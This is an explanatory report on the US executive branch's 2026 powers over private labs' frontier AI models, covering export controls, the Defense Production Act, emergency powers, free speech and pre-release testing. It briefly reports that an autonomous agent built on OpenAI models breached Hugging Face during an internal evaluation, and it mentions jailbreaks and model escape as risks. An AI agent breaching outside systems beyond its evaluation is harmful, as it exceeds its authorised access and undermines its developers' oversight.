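# Should a government's executive branch have the final say over a powerful AI system built by a private lab?

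## Which decisions about an AI system are in dispute, and who makes them now?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single such model can write software, answer scientific questions, find security flaws and work through long tasks with little supervision. In the United States, private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI build these models. The company that trains a model, called its developer or lab, controls the weights, which are the learned numbers that make the model work. This lets the company decide who may use the model and on what terms. During 2026 the US executive branch (the president and the departments and agencies that answer to him) took a growing part in those decisions. Whether it should have the final say depends a good deal on the decision in question.

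Nobody has settled which models count as frontier models. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) designate "covered frontier models" based on their ability to carry out cyber operations. Representative Ted Lieu's bill instead uses two financial tests, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026): training must cost over $100 million in computing, and an operator offering the system to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A model that is cheap to train but very good at breaking into computers could therefore fall under the order but not the bill.

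### From training to withdrawal

Someone has to decide whether to start training a model, let staff use it inside the company, give it to selected customers, release it generally, or sell it to the military, and whether to withdraw it after release.

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI describes its own version of the early steps. Researchers first train and test a model in sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments. Employees then use the model for practical work (internal deployment), and later OpenAI releases it to people and organisations outside the company (external deployment). A model must pass a safety review before each new stage. OpenAI says it has paused internal training at times, and that it held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its own safety standards.

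Decisions made before release became harder to treat as a company's private business in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The breach began inside an internal evaluation and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so a government with a say only over release would have had no say over that model. Lieu introduced his bill two days after the disclosure, but Broadband Breakfast points out that it covers only systems offered to third parties and leaves out incidents during structured testing.

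A model's release is no longer a single event. Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos Preview too good at finding software vulnerabilities for general release and gave it to invited organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic added roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries on 2 June, TechTarget reported in *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*, but still kept the model from the wider public. Organisations that get a model early are known as trusted partners, and choosing them has become one of the most contested decisions.

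Military sales raise a different problem because the customer is the state, and the developer may want to limit how the state uses the product. Anthropic's clash with the Pentagon left the company on a blacklist, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted in June.

Finally, a model can be withdrawn only while its developer runs it on computers the developer controls. Once the weights are published, the developer cannot recall the copies. In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models whose weights had not been published, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that the research firm Gartner called this the first time a government had blocked an AI model that customers were already using.

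### How far the executive can go

Officials can involve themselves at any of these stages. The possible forms of involvement below run roughly from weakest to strongest.

1. Being informed. Officials learn what a developer is doing. In October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump set up to coordinate AI policy, told labs to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.
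2. Testing. Government staff examine a model's capabilities and safeguards before customers get it, which is known as pre-release review. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to this in May 2026.
3. Advising. Officials say what they would prefer and leave the choice with the developer. In June the White House asked OpenAI to delay a broad rollout of its GPT-5.6 model, as Axios reported in *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).
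4. Choosing customers. OpenAI went on to offer GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers whom the administration had approved, roughly 20 of them at first, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).
5. Vetoing. Officials forbid a release or order a withdrawal. The Commerce directive of 12 June barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by cutting off every customer.
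6. Compelling supply. The president could, for instance, invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial output for national defence, to make a developer fill a government contract ahead of its other work.
7. Owning. The government holds the weights and decides everything. Outside AI, the US nuclear weapons laboratories work this way: the state owns them and hires contractors to run them.

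Here, a decision about a model's development, release or use is final if the developer cannot override it, even if a court or legislature can. Vetoes, orders to supply a model, and outright ownership all give the executive this kind of final say. Requiring the developer to report incidents does not, nor does testing a model if the developer may go ahead whatever the results.

Either the developer or government officials can have the final say over who the system's customers are. If they draw up a list together, the developer still decides if it can add a name the officials dislike, but the officials decide if they can strike a name off.

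Government advice is also hard to classify as voluntary, because much depends on what happens to a developer that ignores it. OpenAI announced its restricted launch two weeks after the Commerce Department had acted against Anthropic, its chief rival. OpenAI complied, but said publicly that such a process should not become the long-term default. The Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* reports that Emil Michael, the Super Intelligence Force's vice chair, has since indicated that the administration would probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate". Cato, a libertarian think tank long suspicious of regulators, suggests that this could amount to jawboning, meaning pressure that officials apply without a formal order, and that reading seems fair. But OpenAI never refused, so nobody outside the two parties can say whether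 the White House made a request or gave an order.

### The default: developers decide

No federal statute requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model. The June executive order could not easily have created such a requirement, which the consultancy EY thinks would probably take an act of Congress. Trump also wrote into the order that nothing in its review scheme authorises mandatory approval.

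Four bills before Congress would let the government block or delay AI models, but none is law. In the first week of December 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious bills, named SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER, each of which would let the government block dangerous models. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a fourth, which would require developers to submit covered models to the NSA for a 30-day review, extendable by another 30 days. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying a model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

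So developers decide under their own safety policies. In a safety policy, a developer commits to test its models for dangerous capabilities and to have certain safeguards in place before a model moves to the next stage. The developer writes the policy, judges whether it has complied, and can change the terms. At OpenAI, for example, an internal Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

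The government's main civilian point of contact is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body in the Commerce Department. It tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers and focuses on cyber, biological and chemical risks. Its official page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, because Trump ordered agencies in September to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

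OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with CAISI in 2024, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. With the three companies that joined in May 2026, the agreements cover most of the leading American labs. CAISI's published remit gives it no power to stop a release. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) contrasts it with the federal road safety agency, which crashes cars, publishes the results and sets national standards that manufacturers have to meet. CAISI has no comparable standards to enforce, and it has lately stopped publishing its research.

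Practice since June looks different from the position in law, and people describe it in incompatible ways. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration now dictates which companies and entities get the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official told the same reporters that the administration does not approve private companies' releases. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, writes of a "de facto" licensing system. Hashim and colleagues say that the MONITOR bill, which would require approval before release, would in effect write the administration's current approach into law.

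Outsiders cannot check these claims against the rules. The White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and Conner found it still unpublished a month later. The strongest public evidence is OpenAI's statement in June that only approved customers would get its new model. This shows that officials chose the customers at least once, but the claim that they now do so routinely rests on CNBC's unnamed sources.

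### Three questions that people run together

When OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to approved customers, Representative Lori Trahan complained that appointees were deciding "who's in and who's out" with "No law. No process. No oversight." Trahan wrote the FRONTIER bill, which would give the government power to block models, so she objects to how this government decides rather than to government control over AI. Her complaint makes sense only if three questions are kept separate.

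One dispute is over whether government should make these decisions at all or leave them to the developer. OpenAI has said that safety decisions belong with democratic governments rather than individual companies, and has called for mandatory testing by CAISI. The Decoder notes that such a rule would also suit OpenAI commercially, since large, well-funded firms can more easily afford reviews than small ones. David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to Trump, takes the other side. He warned, according to Axios, that restricting access to the best American models departs from Trump's pro-innovation strategy for winning the AI race.

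Even if government should decide, it remains open which part of government should do it. Congress could write the criteria in advance, a court could rule on each case, or the president and his agencies could use their own judgement. Under a draft bill circulated by Anthropic, only the Commerce Department could act against a model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt it, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The department would have to point to a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, arising from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. Under the SAFE bill, by contrast, the Commerce Secretary could block a release directly. Anthropic temporarily lost two products to a Commerce directive that no judge had approved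 beforehand, so it has an obvious interest in its own proposal, though that does not make the proposal a bad one.

Some of the criticism in 2026 concerns only whether the particular people in office can be trusted. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, and critics fear that political appointees might soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring it prominence and money. But a power given to an office passes to whoever holds that office next. President Biden's order of October 2023 placed testing and reporting duties on developers, and Trump revoked it in January 2025, according to the law firm Linklaters. The Cato Institute worries that "this and any future administration" could use loosely defined powers to punish a company whose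 model it considered too "woke" or too biased.

Whether people trust the current officials does not determine whether they want the executive to have the final say. Someone who trusts those officials may still oppose giving them an unreviewable veto, because others will eventually replace them. People who distrust them may want the presidency to have the power anyway, because they think Congress and the courts move too slowly for a technology that changes from month to month.

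### The main US events of 2026

- April: Anthropic gives its Mythos model to a small group of partners and withholds it from the public.
- 5 May: CAISI announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, a date that comes from Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*.
- 21 May: Trump puts off signing a broader AI order, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*.
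- 2 June: Trump signs the scaled-back order, which sets up voluntary pre-release review.
- 12 June: The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
- 26 June: OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 Sol to approved customers, and Anthropic says it may return Mythos 5 to a select few.
- By 3 July: Commerce lifts the directive, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) relates.
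- 17 July: CNBC reports that the administration now dictates access to new frontier models.
- 21 July: OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face breach.
- August: The White House completes its testing framework without publishing it.
- 29 September: Trump and six technology companies sign a voluntary White House Accord on safety controls and audits, described in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).
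- 4 October: Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force.
- 3 November: Democrats win both houses of Congress in the midterm elections, by the count in Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).
- 10 November: Representatives Gottheimer and Lawler introduce the bill for mandatory NSA review.
- 3 December: Signatories of the Accord agree to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

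## What legal powers does the US executive hold over a private lab's model?

There is no statute on AI releases, so an administration that wants to keep a model off the market has to use a power that Congress wrote for other matters, such as arms exports, steel production or the assets of hostile states. Failing that, it can rely on the president's own authority under the Constitution.

That fallback is weak, for reasons that go back to the Korean War. In 1952 President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. No statute authorised this, and the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Courts now mostly follow Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which ties the president's power to what Congress has done about the matter:

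- If Congress has authorised the action, the president is at his strongest, and a challenger usually has to show that the whole federal government lacks the power.
- If Congress has been silent, the president acts in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where the outcome depends heavily on circumstances.
- If Congress has ruled the action out, expressly or by implication, the president wins only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress cannot take away.

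Jackson put the steel seizure in the last group because Congress had already set other procedures for taking over industrial property. One of them was in the Defense Production Act, and Truman's lawyers told the Court that it was too cumbersome. So the dispute over a private lab's model is largely about whether an existing statute authorises the order.

### Export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) comes closest to fitting. It lets the executive restrict exports for reasons of national security or foreign policy, and the president does not have to declare an emergency first. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system under the Export Administration Regulations. Normally BIS puts an item on a public list, and companies then need a licence to send it to certain countries. A Biden-era rule would have covered model weights in this way,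 but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

BIS can also skip the list and tell a single company, in a confidential "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for a particular item. The letter takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that precede most regulations. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that BIS had earlier used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. The June letter to Anthropic was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

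These letters are supposed to target a particular kind of transaction. The June letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia, China and Venezuela, yet it applied to foreign nationals of every country. Harvard Law Review calls this mismatch odd and adds that Commerce did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Commerce also cited a section of ECRA that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. That section seems to be the stronger legal basis because it does not depend on who the user is.

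Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Foreign persons include engineers on work visas but not US citizens or permanent residents. If BIS controlled a model's weights, a lab would need a licence before giving such an engineer access to them.

Rozenshtein thinks export law applies most clearly to a model's weights, because they are the technology itself. But the weights of a hosted model stay on the developer's servers, so a control on weights alone would restrict the lab's foreign researchers but not ordinary customers. It is disputed whether a customer's remote use of the model is itself an export. The government might instead treat some of the model's answers, such as instructions for building a cyberweapon, as controlled technology. Joe Khawam and Tim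 Schnabel, quoted by the Cato Institute (2026), doubt that rules designed for single transfers between known parties suit a system that produces unlimited answers for strangers.

Scholars therefore disagree about how far ECRA reaches. Rozenshtein calls the legal framework for the June order "facially plausible", while the Harvard Law Review calls the order's backing "novel and uncertain". They disagree less than these phrases suggest, because Rozenshtein also doubts that remote use is an export and thinks a blanket ban would need a strong factual justification.

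A developer has limited options for challenging the letter in court. Congress exempted ECRA from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the part people normally use to sue an agency for acting arbitrarily. The developer can still argue that Commerce went beyond the statute or violated the Constitution. It could also point to an exception for software that is already widely available. Ignoring the letter is unrealistic because wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison.

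The developer could not rely on the disclaimer of mandatory approval in Trump's June order either, because the disclaimer covers only its own section of the order and does not reduce the powers Commerce already had under ECRA. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the letter a stark contradiction of the disclaimer, which is fair as a political criticism.

### The Defense Production Act

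The Defense Production Act (DPA) is mainly a law for obtaining goods and services from companies, whereas export controls restrict what leaves the country. Under the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders* section, the president may act whenever he thinks it "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". He has delegated most of this authority to cabinet departments, and Commerce writes the rules for industrial goods. The powers in the section vary widely in strength.

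The president can put government orders ahead of a company's other work. For a lab, this could mean serving the Pentagon before its commercial customers when computing capacity is short. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that agencies use this priority power routinely, including for software.

The president can also require a company to accept a contract it does not want, if he finds that it can do the work. He can allocate materials, services and facilities "in such manner, upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. The government rationed aluminium and copper this way during the Korean War. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, has found that the executive has barely used the allocation power since, so judges have had few chances to rule on its limits.

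Baker also describes a disagreement over whether the government can make a company supply things it does not normally make. The Department of Homeland Security and its emergency agency have taken the view that it can. Baker thinks Congress would have needed to grant this power clearly, and it did not. The Commerce Department's regulations lend his view some support, since they let a company reject an order for an item or service it does not supply, unless the department directs otherwise.

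This matters for AI because officials could ask a lab for different things. If they want an existing model without the usage limits in its contract, they can argue they are buying the same weights on different terms. The lab can reply that the limits are part of its service and that it sells no unrestricted version to anyone. Charlie Bullock, who has studied the DPA and AI, sees no "slam dunk" for either side. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation clause gives the government the stronger argument, which seems right based on the text alone.

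An order to retrain the model to remove its built-in safeguards would be much harder to defend, since the result looks like a new product. The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused, saying that the government wanted authority "that Congress chose not to confer". The FBI was relying on the All Writs Act, an old procedural statute that fills gaps in the courts' powers. The government would start from a better position under the Defense Production Act, which expressly allows compulsion. But the Act's priority power excludes employment contracts, so officials could use it to order the lab to do the work but not to stop a particular engineer from quitting.

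Before controlling what civilians can buy, the president must also find that a material is scarce and critical, and that defence needs cannot be met without serious disruption to the civilian market. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes this as a condition on the priority and allocation powers generally, but the statute requires the finding only where the government controls the "general distribution" of a material. A lab could argue that its model is a material, and that software anyone can copy at almost no cost is not scarce. The government might answer that access to a hosted model is a service, or that the scarce thing is the computing power behind it.

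The president can also demand information under the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* section, which allows him to require reports, inspect property and take sworn testimony. He must first define the purpose of the inquiry and confirm that no other reliable source already has the data. A company can ask for confidential treatment, but the president may still publish the information if he decides that secrecy harms national defence. Officials could use this power to learn a great deal about an unreleased model, but not to stop its release.

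Refusing such a demand carries a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a frontier lab, but prison is a serious threat to its managers. The government can also ask a federal court to order compliance. Rozenshtein expects that a lab facing a DPA order would comply under protest and ask a judge to suspend it, which can happen within days. Baker points out that officials often don't need to issue an order, because the possibility of one gives them enough leverage.

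The DPA also expires unless Congress renews it. It lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* says that agencies could not issue new priority contracts during the lapse. The Senate text of this year's stopgap funding law, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee as *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moved the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026. Trump signed the funding law on 2 September, according to the White House notice *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* reports that he invoked the DPA for oil production on 22 October, which suggests that the final law included the extension. The power to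 demand information continues for two years after any expiry.

Congress may narrow the DPA when it next passes a longer renewal. A House committee voted 41–0 in April for a bill that would restrict the priority powers to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The bill would remove much of the president's discretion, though he could still declare a national emergency himself.

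### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is the legal basis for most American sanctions. To use it, the president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that originates largely outside the United States, according to the law firm Dorsey's *Supreme Court Update*. The president can then block or regulate dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The Treasury usually carries out the orders. Courts rarely question whether the emergency is real, and if the president objects to ending it, Congress can do so only by overriding a veto.

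Frontier labs have foreign customers, and some have foreign investors, so an administration would have foreign ties to cite if it invoked IEEPA. IEEPA may suit hosted models better than export law in one respect, because sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But IEEPA has an exemption, known as the Berman Amendment, that protects the flow of "informational materials" such as books, films and news. In 2020 two federal judges relied on it to block the first Trump administration's IEEPA restrictions on TikTok. A language model's answers are mostly text, and according to the Harvard Law Review, they arguably fall under the exemption too.

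The Supreme Court narrowed IEEPA further on 20 February 2026 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. Trump had used IEEPA's power to "regulate" imports to impose tariffs on goods from almost every country, but six justices held that the law does not authorise tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the words "cannot bear such weight" and that no earlier president had read them that way, as quoted in SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026).

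The holding itself gives a lab little protection. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs* explains that the Court separated the power to regulate from the power to tax, which the Constitution gives to Congress. An order that blocks a foreign customer from using a model is not a tax, so the executive can still issue one under its ordinary sanctions powers.

The reasoning could matter more. Rozenshtein reads the case as an application of the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear words from Congress before they accept that an agency holds a power of vast importance. A lab would certainly cite the case against a broad reading of the DPA or ECRA, but it should not rely on the case too heavily, because only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined the part of Roberts's opinion that rests on the doctrine.

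### Secrecy laws

Under the president's ordinary classification system, officials generally cannot classify a private lab's commercial model, even if they think it is too dangerous for anyone outside the lab to have. The system covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, which normally excludes such a model. A government contract could change this for work the lab does under it.

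The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to private inventions, but only through the patent office. When somebody files a patent application, defence agencies may inspect it. If an agency decides that disclosure would harm national security, the Commissioner of Patents must order the inventor to keep the invention secret. The order lasts up to a year, and the commissioner can renew it. The inventor can appeal to the Commerce Secretary and claim compensation. Breaking the order can mean up to two years in prison.

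A frontier lab can avoid all this by not applying for a patent. Labs already keep their weights as trade secrets, and a patent would require them to describe the invention publicly. The act might apply to a new training method that a lab chose to patent, but it does not give the executive power over a finished model just because the model is dangerous.

The most far-reaching secrecy law in the United States, the Atomic Energy Act, restricts all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and on the use of those materials to generate energy. This "restricted data" is often called "born secret" because its subject alone makes it restricted, no matter who produced it and without any official having to classify it. On the government's reading, a physicist who worked out a bomb design at home, with her own money, would hold restricted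 data as soon as she wrote it down. Disclosing it can be a crime, and the government can ask a court to block publication in advance.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) treats the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying dangerous AI research. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours strict limits on AI development, so he was likely to look for such a precedent. It is still a good one, because it shows that Congress has been willing to impose secrecy on private ideas that the government had no part in creating.

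The existing law still does not cover AI, because its definition covers nuclear weapons and nuclear materials, and a general-purpose model is neither. If a model produced a workable bomb design, that answer might be restricted data, but it would be hard to argue the same of weights used mostly to write software and summarise documents. Congress could create an equivalent category for AI, and Mark and Scher accept that only Congress could grant the authority.

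### Free speech and property

The First Amendment could block an order against releasing a model, even if a statute clearly authorized the order. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, which means forbidding publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the Nixon administration could not stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Several justices also stressed that Congress had given the president no power to seek such a ban.

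The government did better in 1979, when a federal judge in Wisconsin blocked the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Unlike in 1971, a statute specifically covered the information, and the judge thought that wrongly allowing publication might contribute to nuclear war. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar material, so no appeals court decided whether the judge was right.

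Neither case involved software. The leading software case is *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, and export rules required him to get a licence first. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in California held that the code was speech and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint. The panel's reasoning depended on people reading source code to exchange ideas. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and the rehearing never took place. *Bernstein* is therefore a weaker precedent than its fame suggests, although another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

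The EFF, a digital rights group that fought the encryption cases, argues that export controls on language models threaten the same freedom. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They also regard limits on open release or on access through an interface as a form of prior restraint. Rozenshtein considers the law unsettled and notes that several justices in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) were sceptical about how far protection for automated curation should extend.

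Weights seem to me a poor match for Bernstein's code, because nobody reads billions of numbers to learn what their author thinks. The stronger speech claim is about the text the model produces and users want to receive. The government would reply that it is restricting a tool because of what the tool can do, and courts tend to allow more regulation of that kind. A vague order based on the opinions in a model's answers would be far more vulnerable in court than one based on measured hacking ability.

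The lab might also demand money under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property, so a lab forced to hand over its weights would have a serious claim. A lab that was only barred from selling its model would have a weaker one. During the Second World War the government ordered non-essential gold mines to close, and in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) the Court held that this was not a taking, because the government had never taken possession of the mines. A successful takings claim usually leads to payment but leaves the order in force.

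### An order to release a model to nobody

Suppose a lab has finished training a model and is ready to sell it, but the president signs an order forbidding its release to anyone, including Americans.

The Atomic Energy Act does not apply because the model is not nuclear data, and the Invention Secrecy Act does not apply because the lab has not sought a patent. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) could support a ban on some foreign dealings, but a sale by an American company to an American customer involves little foreign property for the president to regulate, even if he declares an emergency over foreign hackers.

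Export law would give the executive more power. The Commerce Department could send the lab a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person received the weights, and perhaps before any foreign person used the model. On its face, though, the letter could not forbid sales to US citizens and permanent residents. It would block their access too only if the lab could not reliably tell them apart from foreigners. In June, this led Anthropic to shut off all its customers. A lab that checked passports and served a few hundred American companies could keep operating.

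The export rules largely exempt published software, so a lab could argue that they don't cover model weights it has put online for everyone, even though letting foreigners download the weights seems like a clear export. The government would surely contest this, and the lab would be taking an enormous risk by testing it.

The DPA's allocation clause is the best textual basis for a ban that covers Americans. The president might reserve the model for defence agencies and allocate nothing to civilian buyers. In April 2020 the federal emergency agency used the DPA to block exports of masks and gloves that it had not approved, but it wanted those masks for American hospitals. Here the president wants nobody to have the model. It is a stretch to call that an allocation, and a court that had just refused to find a tariff power in the word "regulate" might well reject that reading. The order would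 have a better chance if the military really did need all of the model's computing capacity.

The remaining possible source of power is the president's own constitutional authority. The president would argue that Congress has not legislated on AI releases, which puts him in what Justice Jackson called the "zone of twilight", where the division of power between president and Congress is uncertain. He would add that an imminent attack justifies acting without waiting for Congress. The lab would answer that Congress legislated on exports and went no further, and that it is still considering bills that would create this power. Pending bills are weaker evidence of what Congress intends than a rejected bill, so the lab could not easily show that Congress had forbidden the order. But congressional silence is a weak basis for shutting down a private company's main product, and the Supreme Court ruled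 against Truman's seizure of the steel mills even during the Korean War.

I don't think any of these powers would legally support the order as the president wrote it, if the lab challenged it all the way through the courts. An export letter might achieve the same result in practice, and a Defense Production Act order might survive for a while. The lab would probably hold the model back while it sued, and few judges would want to allow its release within days despite a warning that people could die. A delay of a few months may be all the president needs, given how quickly rivals catch up.

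## How does the US executive review models before release?

The administration usually doesn't need any of these powers, because developers let officials test their models without being ordered to. Officials built up the testing arrangements during 2026 through agreements in May, an executive order in June and an unpublished framework in August.

### Testing agreements with CAISI

CAISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, under President Biden. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the new name as a break with regulation "used under the guise of national security", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI's main work stayed much the same. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

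When Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed up that month, OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements to match Trump's July 2025 AI Action Plan. Developers often give CAISI a version of a model with its safeguards weakened or removed, according to NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. Testers can then see what the model can do when it doesn't refuse, which matters because users may later find a jailbreak, a way around the refusals. Specialists from other agencies can join in through the TRAINS Taskforce, and CAISI can test a model again after release.

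The agreements became public one day after reports that Anthropic's Mythos had prompted the White House to consider mandatory review. The five companies are unlikely to have negotiated them in a day, but the prospect of stricter review may have helped secure them. Tom's Hardware noted at the time that it was unclear how the agreements would fit with a review scheme created by executive order.

### The draft that Trump did not sign

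Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May, with technology executives beside him, but he called off the signing. Developers could have given officials access to a frontier model up to 90 days before its wider release under the draft order, according to Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public* reports that the White House also wanted developers to keep officials informed about forthcoming models.

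Trump cited the length of the review among his concerns when he pulled the draft, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models*. This is a slightly odd objection to a voluntary scheme, since a company that disliked a 90-day review could have declined it. The objection makes more sense if people in the White House expected the leading labs to feel obliged to take part. Officials had argued for weeks about how restrictive and how mandatory the programme should be, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

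### What the order of 2 June provides

The order that Trump signed twelve days later cut the 90 days to 30. Section 3, in the text that the White House published, sets out the process and gave officials 60 days to build it:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified benchmark that measures how good AI models are at cyber operations. They also set the score at which a model counts as a covered frontier model.
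2. The director of the NSA decides which models meet that threshold, after consulting CISA, the Pentagon and two senior White House advisers.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing qualifies.
4. If the model qualifies, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Officials have to protect the company's secrets and guard against misuse by insiders.
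5. The developer and the government work together to choose the trusted partners, partly so that critical infrastructure gets better cyber defences.

A final clause rules out reading any of this as authority for a mandatory licence or pre-clearance requirement.

Under the text of the June order, the 30 days end when the first outside partners get the model, although press reports often describe them as a period before public release. The order doesn't limit how long the partner stage may last before everyone else gets access. If Gizmodo's description of the draft is accurate, its 90 days ran up to wider release, so the two figures measure different periods. A model could spend 30 days with the government and another 60 with selected partners, and that would be consistent with the June order.

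Trump also didn't specify what should happen if testers find something alarming. The order doesn't define a failing result, include a procedure for extending the review, or require anyone to publish the results. Officials could presumably ask the developer to wait or fix the problem, but any power to require this would have to come from outside the order.

The benchmark covers only cyber capability. A model that was mediocre at hacking but good at designing pathogens would not be a covered frontier model, though CAISI could still test it under its own agreements. CAISI is in charge under those agreements, but under the order the NSA, an intelligence agency, decides which models are covered. Commerce, CAISI's parent department, is only one of the bodies that the agencies building the benchmark must consult.

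### GPT-5.6

OpenAI began previewing GPT-5.6 to the government about a month before launch, when the new process did not yet exist. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model at the White House in early June. OpenAI thought it might have to stagger the release, but it did not expect officials to approve each customer or limit the launch to around 20 partners, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

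Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to limit the rollout of GPT-5.6. Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company in advance to restrict a launch. A source familiar with the matter said the offices made the request because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. The source denied that the administration had suddenly become more heavy-handed and said it now treated models of that calibre this way.

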